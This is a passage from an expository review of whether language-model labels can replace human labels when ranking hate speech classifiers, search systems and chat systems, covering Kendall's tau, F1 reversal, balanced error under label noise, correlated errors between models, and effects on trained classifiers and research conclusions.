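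Piot and colleagues didn't include any trained classifiers. BERT and the two older networks that Mathew and colleagues trained on HateXplain would be an obvious place to start. Scoring their predictions against both Nemo's labels and the human majority would show whether the two still rank systems in the same order when the errors are real. Three classifiers are too few for a reliable tau, but adding versions trained on other datasets would soon bring the total to a dozen.

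### Search engines ranked by model labels

Search researchers have compared rankings of this kind using real systems. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), research teams run their search systems on the same queries, and assessors label the results as relevant or not. Like hate speech labels, these relevance labels are expensive, partly subjective and mainly useful for finding out which system is better.

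Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, describe how the case for model labels developed. In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to relabel results from TREC 2021. The ranking of systems based on these labels had a tau of 0.86 with the human ranking, but the researchers still argued against giving up human assessors. Upadhyay and colleagues later used a labelling tool called UMBRELA on 75 systems from TREC 2024, found a tau of 0.89, and concluded that its labels could replace fully manual ones.

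Clarke and Dietz objected that some of the 75 systems were so poor that any evaluation could have picked them out. When they removed the bottom 15, tau fell to 0.84, which is still good, with 8% of the remaining pairs in the wrong order. Among the 20 best systems, however, tau was only 0.51, with 24% of the pairs in the wrong order. UMBRELA's labels placed the best system by human labels sixth and the fifth-best first.

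The drop among the top systems matters because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. For hate speech, the high taus from a range of artificial classifiers may be weak evidence that model labels can correctly order two good classifiers a few points apart. But part of the drop may come from the human labels, since assessors had labelled results for only 27 queries and a second group of people might also have ordered the top 20 differently. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be statistical noise, so the 0.51 is better treated as a reason for doubt than as a measure of UMBRELA's error.

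The comparison had one large outlier, a system that ranked fifth by model labels and 28th by human labels. Clarke's own team had built it to do well under automatic grading.

Honest developers could also weaken the evaluation without meaning to. Labelling a passage for relevance and deciding where to rank it are much the same task, so a tool like UMBRELA can improve a search engine as well as grade it. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by using UMBRELA's labels to reorder the results of every TREC system. The human labels showed that this consistently improved the systems, so developers would have a good reason to do it. But when UMBRELA then graded the reordered results, its ranking matched the human one much less well:

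| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, reordered results |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The scores were also inflated, with twelve systems scoring above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. The simulation is an extreme case, because every system used the same labels it was later scored against. A hate speech classifier trained on a language model's labels and then scored by the same model would be in a similar position.

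### The best systems and statistical significance

David Otero and Javier Parapar, two of the four researchers behind the hate speech study, had already published doubts about this use of tau. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) studied the 2019 to 2023 editions of a TREC competition, which had 35 to 100 systems a year. People had labelled results for some queries, and GPT-4 had labelled the rest.

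The systems were scored with average precision and NDCG. Average precision is higher when a system places relevant results ahead of irrelevant ones, and NDCG also accounts for how relevant each result is. Tau between the system rankings from human labels and those from model labels ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 with average precision and from 0.80 to 0.90 with NDCG. A version of tau that gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking was lower every year, ranging from 0.49 to 0.72 with average precision and from 0.77 to 0.85 with NDCG.

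A third measure, rank-biased overlap, concentrated on roughly the first three or four systems and gave much less consistent results. On its scale of 0 to 1, the overlap with NDCG was 0.93 in 2019 and 0.97 in 2021, so the leading systems were almost the same under both sets of labels. In 2020 it was only 0.54, even though ordinary tau that year was the highest of the five, at 0.90. Otero and colleagues conclude that model labels are unfair at ranking the best systems. The figures suggest a slightly different conclusion, that model labels rank the top systems correctly in some years but not in others, and that tau can't be used to tell these years apart.

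Changing the labels also badly hurt the rankings of some individual systems. In 2020, about four in five of the 59 systems changed position, mostly by a small amount, but across the five years a few systems moved by more than 40 places. A tau of 0.85 therefore does not guarantee that any particular system is ranked accurately.

Researchers usually test whether one system's lead over another could be due to the choice of queries. Otero and colleagues also ran this significance test for every pair of systems, once with human labels and once with GPT-4's, at a 5% significance level. GPT-4's labels confirmed 80–98% of the significant differences found with human labels, depending on the year and the measure. But they also showed a significant difference for 54–94% of the pairs where the human labels showed none.

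Many more queries had model labels than human labels (157 against 43 in 2019, for instance), and a test on more queries can detect smaller differences. The researchers therefore drew random samples of the model-labelled queries to make the numbers equal. The share of false significant differences fell to between 36% and 72%, and the share of real ones that the labels confirmed fell to between 68% and 94%.

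These rates are higher than the 5% that one might expect from the test, but that figure applies to pairs of systems that are equally good. Many pairs without a significant difference on 43 queries are probably not equal, and there may have been too few human labels to show the difference. The two sets of labels also cover entirely different queries, so if a system is unusually good at the model-labelled ones, its advantage would look like an error by GPT-4.

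Comparing two halves of the human-labelled queries would provide a better baseline. If one half often showed significant differences that the other didn't, much of the disagreement would come from the queries. Otero and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their study shows that significance tests often disagree when the labels and the queries both change, but not how much of that disagreement is due to the model.

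Their concern still applies to the hate speech experiment. Piot and colleagues used ordinary tau over the full range of classifiers, without giving extra weight to the best ones or testing for significance. A lead of 0.02 under Llama's labels could separate a perfect classifier from a terrible one, or it could be chance, and a researcher can't tell which from tau alone.

### Five judges and nine chat systems

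Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested newer judges on a different kind of task. They had five models judge 4,000 contests between nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user sends one request to two anonymous chat systems and votes for the better answer. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie. Han and Kim then ranked the systems from the wins and losses, once using the users' votes and once using each judge's choices.

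The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and thresholds before they collected the main results. They predicted that the judges' kappas with the users would be low, with a median below 0.6, but that the median tau would be above 0.8. This is essentially the claim that Piot and colleagues make about hate speech. The median kappa was below 0.6 as predicted, but the median tau was not above 0.8.

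| Judge | Kappa with users | Tau | Swapped pairs out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 4 |

The median tau of the five judges was 0.667. The original plan had six judges, but Han and Kim dropped one after seeing the results of the three Claude models. They disclose the change and explain that they didn't open an account with another hosting service. A sixth judge could have raised the median to at most 0.778, which is still below the threshold.

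The kappas somewhat understate the judges' quality. The researchers kept only contests where the user chose a winner, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement. If users chose the left and right answers equally often, the kappas imply that Flash-Lite agreed with the user in about 70% of the contests where it picked a winner, and Luna in about 54%. Each contest also had only one vote, from a user whose taste may have been unusual.

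In the flipping experiment, Llama had a kappa of 0.029 on HateXplain and a tau of 0.846. Luna, which ranked the nine real systems, had a slightly higher kappa of 0.052 but a tau of only 0.167. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and Llama's ranking rested on many more items. Still, the difference is roughly what one would expect if artificial classifiers with random errors are unusually easy to rank. A judge needed noticeably better agreement with people to rank the real systems well, though a kappa of about 0.3 was enough for a tau of 0.89.

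With only nine systems, tau is too coarse to show whether a judge's errors are random. For all five judges, tau was within the range that random disagreement could produce. The pattern of the errors is better evidence. Compared with the users' votes, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own company, Haiku disfavoured its own company's systems, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. For example, users ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth.

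Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge doesn't necessarily make its result match the human one. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference and drew repeated samples of their contests. For 22 of the pairs, 25 contests were enough for Haiku's and Flash-Lite's verdicts to match the human result at least 95% of the time. This was better than the users' own votes, which needed 50 or more contests for eight of the pairs. But even with up to 100 contests, where that many were available, Sonnet fell short of 95% on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

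The bigger Claude models did worse than Haiku, the smallest of the three. Users vote for the answer they like, while a more capable model may give more weight to correctness, so this result doesn't mean the bigger models are worse judges of quality. The study ran Luna with reasoning switched off, and that setting, rather than the model itself, may explain its poor result.

A researcher without human labels might hope to catch a bad judge by asking a second one from another company. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite on the same 23 pairs:

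| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a significant winner | Winner matches the users' |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring agreement with another judge removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but it left no conclusion for 15 of the 23 pairs. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other didn't help, because each made one mistake and it was the same one. Agreement alone can't show a researcher which judge to trust, because two judges can agree even when one is poor. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to decide, and Piot and colleagues require the same check before anyone uses a model to rank hate speech classifiers.

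## When wrong labels still produce the right ranking

Piot and colleagues built their artificial classifiers by flipping human labels at random. Some algebra shows that a judge needs to know little about hate speech to rank such classifiers correctly.

### Why random flipping favours the judge

Suppose the judge matches the human majority on a share a of the posts, and a classifier has a flip rate of p. With only two labels, the classifier agrees with the judge when both are right or both are wrong. Because the flips are random, they fall equally often on posts the judge labels correctly and on posts it gets wrong. The classifier's expected accuracy against the judge is therefore

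a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − (2a − 1)p

This score falls steadily as p rises, provided a is above one half. A judge that is right on 80% of posts scores a perfect classifier at 0.80 and a classifier with 20% of its labels flipped at 0.68. With a judge that is right on 55% of posts, the scores are 0.55 and 0.53. The second gap is much smaller, but the order is the same, and with enough posts tau would be close to 1 in both cases.

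A judge can easily be right on more than half the posts when most of them are harmless. If 30% of posts are hateful, a judge that labels every post "not hate" has an a of 0.70 and a kappa of 0. It gives a classifier with flip rate p a score of 0.70 − 0.40p, so it also ranks the artificial classifiers perfectly. This score is the share of posts the classifier leaves unflagged. Random flipping changes more labels from "not hate" to "hate" than the reverse, so the worse classifiers flag more posts and score lower. Among real classifiers, the same judge would give a perfect score to one that never flags anything.

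### How F1 can reverse the order

Piot and colleagues used F1, which would give every classifier a score of 0 against a judge that never flags. A judge that flags a few posts at random is more interesting. Let h be the share of posts that are hateful, r the share the judge flags, and q the share the classifier flags. Flipping changes q to

q = h + (1 − 2h)p

which rises with p whenever hate is in the minority. If the judge's labels are unrelated to the truth, it and the classifier both flag a share qr of the posts, and F1 is 2qr / (q + r). That also rises with q. Worse classifiers flag more posts, so they get higher scores.

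The table shows this for a judge that flags a random 10% of posts when 30% are hateful.

| Labels flipped | Posts the classifier flags | F1 against people | F1 against the judge | Accuracy against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 38% | 0.71 | 0.158 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 62% | 0.13 | 0.172 | 0.40 |

The same worthless labels rank the classifiers correctly by accuracy and backwards by F1.

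A judge that does better than chance can overcome this effect. The same algebra shows that F1 falls as classifiers get worse only if the judge's precision is above (h + r) / (1 + 2r). In the table's example, this threshold is 33%, while random flagging gives a precision of 30%. The threshold rises with the share of posts the judge flags.

This could explain why DeepSeek's ranking was nearly reversed on one dataset. The published kappas and the shares of hateful posts are enough to calculate how rarely DeepSeek would have to flag posts for F1 to rank the classifiers correctly:

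| Dataset | DeepSeek's kappa | F1 order is right if it flags | Reported tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETESTS | 0.042 | under about 14% of posts | 0.893 |
| HateXplain | 0.005 | under about 4.6% of posts | 0.419 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | −0.017 | never | −0.747 |

The explanation fits Measuring Hate Speech well. When kappa is negative, F1 rises as classifiers get worse, whatever share of the posts DeepSeek flags. If it flagged 5%, a perfect classifier would get an F1 of about 0.07, and one with 85% of its labels flipped would get about 0.10. Their accuracies would be 0.71 and 0.35. If Piot and colleagues had ranked the classifiers by accuracy, DeepSeek would probably have looked like an excellent judge.

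HateXplain fits less well. Judging by the kappas, DeepSeek flagged about 7.5% of those posts, or perhaps 6.5% judging by its F1 gap. Both rates are above 4.6%, so the ranking should have been mildly reversed, yet tau was positive. F1 was expected to rise by less than 0.01 from the best classifier to the worst, so chance could have outweighed the rise, particularly if each classifier kept the flips of the one before. DeepSeek's flagging rates would settle this, but the paper doesn't report them for the labels used to calculate its kappas.

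### A measure that tolerates some wrong labels

Accuracy and F1 both depend on how many posts the judge and the classifier flag. Balanced error largely avoids this by averaging two error rates, the share of hateful posts a classifier misses and the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives an equation for how wrong labels change balanced error. The paper is about training classifiers, but the equation holds for any classifier, so it also applies to ranking them.

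One case they cover is class-conditional noise. Every hateful post has the same chance of getting a wrong label, whatever it contains, and every harmless post has the same chance too, though the two chances can differ. Let x be the share of the judge's "hate" labels that are wrong and y the share of its "not hate" labels that are wrong. Then

balanced error against the judge = (1 − x − y) × true balanced error + (x + y)/2

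The judge's errors shrink the differences between classifiers and shift all the scores, but they don't change the order as long as x + y is below 1. In the earlier 100-post example, 5 of the model's 25 "hate" labels were wrong, so x is 0.20, and 10 of its other 75 labels were wrong, so y is 0.13. Classifiers with true balanced errors of 0, 0.10 and 0.20 would have errors of 0.17, 0.23 and 0.30 when measured against its labels.

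The same equation holds for AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one. AUC suits classifiers that give each post a score instead of a yes or no.

If the judge's labels are unrelated to the truth, x + y is 1 and every classifier gets a balanced error of 0.5. Chance then decides the ranking, whereas F1 would push it backwards. If x + y is above 1, the order reverses, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes that the labels must then be flipped. x + y is above 1 whenever kappa is below 0, so DeepSeek's ranking on Measuring Hate Speech would have been backwards by balanced error too. With balanced error, the flipping experiment would mostly have tested whether each judge's kappa was above 0.

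Accuracy, by contrast, can reverse the ranking. Suppose 30% of posts are again hateful, and a judge misses half of them but never flags a harmless post. One classifier catches all the hate and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts, so its true accuracy is 93%. Another flags nothing, so its true accuracy is 70%. Measured against the judge's labels, the first classifier's accuracy is 78% and the second's is 85%. Balanced error against the same labels ranks them correctly, at 0.13 and 0.50. It would also correct the ranking under Nemo, whose labels gave a program that flags everything a higher F1 than a perfect classifier. Against Nemo's labels, the program's balanced error would be about 0.50 and the perfect classifier's about 0.30.

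Menon and colleagues also showed that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only balanced error and its multiples have this property for every mixture of errors. Accuracy keeps it when hateful and harmless posts are equally likely to be mislabelled. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) likewise finds that accuracy loses its robustness once the two probabilities differ. F1 is harder to analyse, and *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best achievable balanced error and AUC from imperfect labels, leaves F1-type measures for future work.

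The result holds even if some posts have no obvious correct label, which is helpful for hate speech, but it requires the judge and the classifier to err independently given the true label. Random flips meet this condition because they don't depend on what the posts contain. For real classifiers, class-conditional noise would mean that the judge was as likely to miss a veiled insinuation as an open death threat. The evidence on irony, dialect and target groups suggests otherwise, and a classifier may well make errors on the same posts.

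### When a classifier shares the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of posts. Classifier A is right on 90%, and its errors have no connection with the judge's. Classifier B is right on 85%, but all its errors are on posts that the judge also gets wrong. The judge gives A

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

B disagrees with the judge only on the 5% of posts where B is right and the judge is wrong. B therefore scores 0.95, which is 21 points higher than the better classifier.

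Such complete overlap is unlikely, but the order changes well before that. If s is the share of posts on which the judge and a classifier are both wrong, then

agreement = 1 − judge's error rate − classifier's error rate + 2s

If B's errors overlapped with the judge's only by chance, 20% of them would fall on posts the judge gets wrong, since the judge is wrong on 20% of all posts. B would then score 0.71, three points behind A. If 30% of B's errors fall there instead, the two classifiers tie at 0.74, which hides A's true lead of five points.

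Researchers often express overlap as an error correlation, where 0 means two systems err independently and 1 means they err on exactly the same items. B ties with A at a correlation of only about 0.1. The next table uses the correlations between models found in two studies discussed below.

| Error correlation with the judge | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0.740 | 0.710 |
| 0 for A, 0.39 for B | 0.740 | 0.821 |
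| 0.39 for both | 0.834 | 0.821 |
| 0.56 for both | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The third and fourth rows are more encouraging, because A stays ahead when both classifiers share the judge's errors to the same degree. But its lead shrinks from five points to about one, and then to less than half a point. The scores also rise as the judge becomes less useful, because shared errors count as correct answers.

A judge's mistakes also limit how much quality its scores can measure. A perfect classifier scores 0.80 against this judge's labels, while an exact copy of the judge scores 1. When the systems are better than the judge, a developer who tries to raise their scores further is partly training them to copy the judge's mistakes.

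### How often models share errors

The danger therefore depends on how much real models' errors overlap. The largest early study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public set of test results, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM, against 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, against 13% by chance.

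Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they differed in both company and architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a still higher figure. Models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

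These percentages don't transfer directly to hate speech. With only two labels, two models that are both wrong about a post always give the same wrong answer, so the similarity of their mistakes depends only on whether they are wrong about the same posts. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that accounts for both whether models are wrong on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answers. It works like kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies, because two models that are each 90% accurate will agree often even if they share no errors. Across 130 models and two sets of difficult questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

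Goel and colleagues also tested whether this similarity affects judging. Nine models graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors more closely resembled their own. This held for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

The order changed in one case, where Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41%. Written answers are a different test, so the true gap may not be ten points, but it would be surprising if Llama were worse. The study can't prove that similarity caused the high scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge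 without also changing its ability.

Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used a judge model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This compresses the middle of the ranking and can change the order at the top, because a correct answer is marked wrong whenever the judge's own answer is incorrect.

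*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured error correlation directly. It tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one chosen by a majority of 100 people, which makes this task closer to hate speech detection than most. The average error correlation was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

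By a standard formula, k judges with an average error correlation of φ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, so Kohli's nine judges were worth about 2.2. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, got 2.6 votes from 21 combinations of models and prompts. In that study, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so choosing a judge from a different family reduces the overlap but leaves much of it.

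In some cases, using different models may not reduce shared errors at all. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The correlation estimate is rough (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68) because each model made only about 30 errors. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where their accuracy was only 71%, the correlation was 0.60.

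Judges with very different abilities shared far fewer errors. The average error correlation between the strongest models and five small open ones was only 0.07. Different error rates explain some of the drop, since two judges can't have a correlation of 1 if one errs three times as often as the other, but correlations up to about 0.5 were still possible at these accuracies. A strong judge might therefore share few errors with a small hate speech classifier such as BERT, unless the classifier was trained on labels from a model similar to the judge. None of these studies tested that combination.

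Error correlations are also harder to interpret when models flag posts at a different rate than people do. Two judges that each flagged a random 7.5% of HateXplain's posts would have an error correlation of 0.68, because both would miss most of the hate. Balanced error can handle that kind of overlap. If Llama and DeepSeek both flagged 7.5%, the published kappas imply an error correlation of about 0.87, so they apparently shared more errors than their low flagging rates explain. A clearer test is to check whether the classifier misses a larger share of the hateful posts that the judge missed than of those the judge caught. The same test can be applied to false alarms on harmless posts.

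Mistakes in the human labels can also look like errors that models share. Han and Kim looked at 2,351 contests between chat systems in which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner. All three disagreed with the user in 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. But each contest had only one vote, so a user with unusual taste would make every good judge disagree at once. Similarly, when a HateXplain post has a doubtful majority label, a classifier that shares the judge's "error" may be right.

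### Close classifiers and limited test sets

Even when its errors are independent, a judge needs more posts than people do to find the better classifier. A judge with accuracy a multiplies the true lead by 2a − 1, so an 80% accurate judge shrinks it to 0.6 of its size, while the random variation between samples stays about the same. The judge therefore needs about 1/(2a − 1)² times as many posts, which is 2.8 times as many at 80% accuracy. The table gives the approximate number of posts needed for a 95% chance of ranking two classifiers correctly when they and the judge all err independently.

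| True accuracies | Human labels | Judge 80% accurate | Judge 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | 240 | 660 | 6,000 |
| 90% and 89% | 5,100 | 14,000 | 127,000 |

HateXplain's original test sample has about 1,900 posts. With that many posts, human labels would rank a 90% accurate classifier above an 89% accurate one about 84% of the time, and labels from the 80% accurate judge would do so about 73% of the time. Part of any disagreement between the human and judge rankings would therefore come from the small sample rather than bad labels. A test with a wide range of flip rates mostly avoids this problem, because few of its classifiers are so close in accuracy.

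Asking more judges about the same posts doesn't replace a larger sample. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers on panels of 100 pairs, with ten judges voting on each pair. They found a significant difference in 79% of the panels when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. More than a quarter of the panels seemed conclusive only because the judges had repeated each other's errors.

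Adding more posts reduces the effect of random variation, but not of shared errors. If B scores ahead of A in expectation because it shares errors with the judge, a larger test set only makes the wrong result look more certain. Han and Kim cite work by Dorner and colleagues (2025) showing that such bias can distort rankings even when the judge is highly accurate. They also cite a more reassuring study by Brocai and Becker (2026), who ranked texts and found that disagreements were concentrated among pairs of similar quality, where a wrong order matters little.

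But researchers often need to compare classifiers that are close in accuracy, and a few extra errors shared with the judge can reverse their ranking. On 1,000 posts, classifiers that are 90% and 89% accurate make 100 and 110 errors. If the judge is 80% accurate and errors are independent, it would share about 20 errors with the first classifier and 22 with the second. If it shared 26 with the second instead, it would rank the worse classifier first.

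## Effects on trained classifiers and research findings, and correction with human labels

Researchers also use model labels to train classifiers and to study questions such as which groups receive the most hate speech. A wrong label then matters if it changes what the classifier learns or what the researchers conclude.

### Training classifiers on German TikTok comments

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested whether classifiers learn better from human labels or from a language model's labels. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and had Llama 3.3 70B pick out the 25,974 about immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these as anti-immigrant or not. The researchers set aside 1,200 comments with at least three human labels each for tuning and testing, and used the other 3,800, with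 one label each, for training. GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 122B, an open model, each labelled all 25,974 immigration comments.

People and models answered the same two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed those groups negatively, for instance by blaming them for social problems. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. The hostel-and-bikes post would probably count, because it mentions asylum seekers and hints that they steal. The researchers used two questions because people had agreed very little in a pilot with only one (Fleiss's kappa of 0.175). With two, agreement was closer to what is usual in this field, with an alpha of 0.43 to 0.49.

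They then trained four small language models on each set of labels, ten times each, and tested them against the majority human label. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for anti-immigrant and other comments.

| Training labels | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
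| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| About 24,700 from Qwen 3.5 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.739 |

On gbert-base and xlm-r-base, GPT-5.2's advantage came entirely from the larger number of labels. On german-bert, the extra labels made the classifier worse, and human labels still gave better results. Using ten training runs may make these differences look more certain than they are. Every run used the same test set of about 1,020 comments, roughly 220 of them anti-immigrant, so a different sample could change some of the results.

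Hakimi and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2's labels cost $28, plus $6 for the Llama filter, and that the 3,800 human labels cost $316. However, they calculated the human figure by spreading the study's $416 evenly over 5,000 comments, although each test comment had three or six labels and each training comment had only one. Dividing the cost of the main labelling round by the number of labels instead gives about $165 for the training labels, which is five or six times the cost of using GPT-5.2 rather than ten. The workers' pay for that round covered about ten seconds per comment. A second or third label for each training comment might have produced better classifiers, but would have cost more.

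The study also tested active learning, in which the classifier selects the comments for people or models to label next. Starting from 30 labelled comments, each classifier selected 50 more in each of ten rounds. None of the four selection methods reliably beat random selection, with either human or model labels. This may be because the Llama filter had already removed most irrelevant comments, so active learning could still help on an unfiltered pool.

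The abstract's claim that the advantage of model labels depends on the two-question format holds for the smaller training set, where GPT-5.2's answers to two questions produced better classifiers than its answers to a single question, by 0.018 to 0.050. With the full pool, the two formats were within 0.021 of each other. The format had a clearer effect on particular topics. GPT-5.2 labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant with one question. With two questions it labelled 34%, almost exactly the human rate.

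No format corrected the labels on comments about border control. GPT-5.2 labeled these comments anti-immigrant 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen 55 points more often. A classifier trained on these labels to find hostility could therefore flag criticism of border policy. Okpala and Cheng's classifiers had a similar problem with African-American English. The border comments had little effect on the overall scores, so a researcher who checked only F1 would miss the problem.

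Classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged about 2.1 comments for every anti-immigrant one they missed. The ratio was the same with GPT-5.2's full set of labels but rose to 3.2 with Qwen's. Both sets of model labels made classifiers more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels had confidence above 90% in 2–14% of their errors, compared with 11–30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for Qwen's. A platform that sends only low-confidence decisions to human moderators would catch fewer mistakes with a classifier trained on model labels.

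### How often model labels change a study's conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, three of them on hate speech. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether one group of texts gets a certain label more often than another, for example whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and checked whether the conclusion changed.

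| Source of labels | Finds a difference that human labels don't show | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. For GPT-4o, it is (26% + 32% + 4%) / 2, or 31%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

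GPT-4o's labels produced false differences three times as often as random labels did, which suggests that its errors are systematic. Suppose people label 20% of 2,000 posts about Christians and 20% of 2,000 posts about Muslims as hateful. If a model flags 20% of the posts about Christians but 24% of those about Muslims, the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.002), even though it comes entirely from the model's errors. This is a realistic risk, since all nine models in the Rasch study flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted.

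High accuracy reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion but doesn't eliminate it. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 had a 50% risk. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some tasks about ideology and framing. It was highest when the result from human labels was close to the significance threshold, where the rate of false differences approached 70%. How well people agreed on a task didn't predict its risk.

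Some of these wrong conclusions are borderline, such as when a p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06. Baumann and colleagues compared the estimates directly and found that the human and model results differed significantly in 58–66% of the cases with a wrong conclusion, depending on the model; the rest may be sampling noise. They also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct, so their error rates are hard to apply to hate speech datasets that keep contested posts.

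The study also looked at deliberate manipulation. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 attempts, and 90 independent tests of a true null hypothesis would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The 94% is therefore not evidence that any particular model is bad, but it is a reason for researchers to choose the model and prompt before they see the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried.

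### Sending disagreements to a second person

People can also check some of the labels before anyone uses them. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) did this for claims in 521 messages from a white supremacist forum, 227 of them hateful. The labels marked each of the 1,615 claims as important enough to fact-check, factual but unimportant, or not factual.

One expert labelled every claim, and a model labelled each claim three times. If the model's majority label matched the expert's, that label became final. If the two labels differed, or the model gave three different labels, a second expert decided. This expert saw both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and could reject both.

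Of the 12 open models tested, OLMo 2 32B agreed with the first expert most often, on 59% of the claims in hateful messages and 58% of the other claims (κ = 0.365 overall). At that rate, the second expert would have to decide roughly 670 claims. Together, the two experts would label about 2,300 claims, 30% fewer than if both had labelled everything. Ocampo and colleagues report that the workflow reduced human effort without lowering the quality of the labels.

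The saving is modest because a person still labels every claim. The workflow also can't catch errors that the first expert and the model share. If the expert mislabels 15% of the claims and the model makes the same mistake on a third of those, 5% of the final labels will be wrong and no second person will have seen them.

### Testing a model against individual annotators

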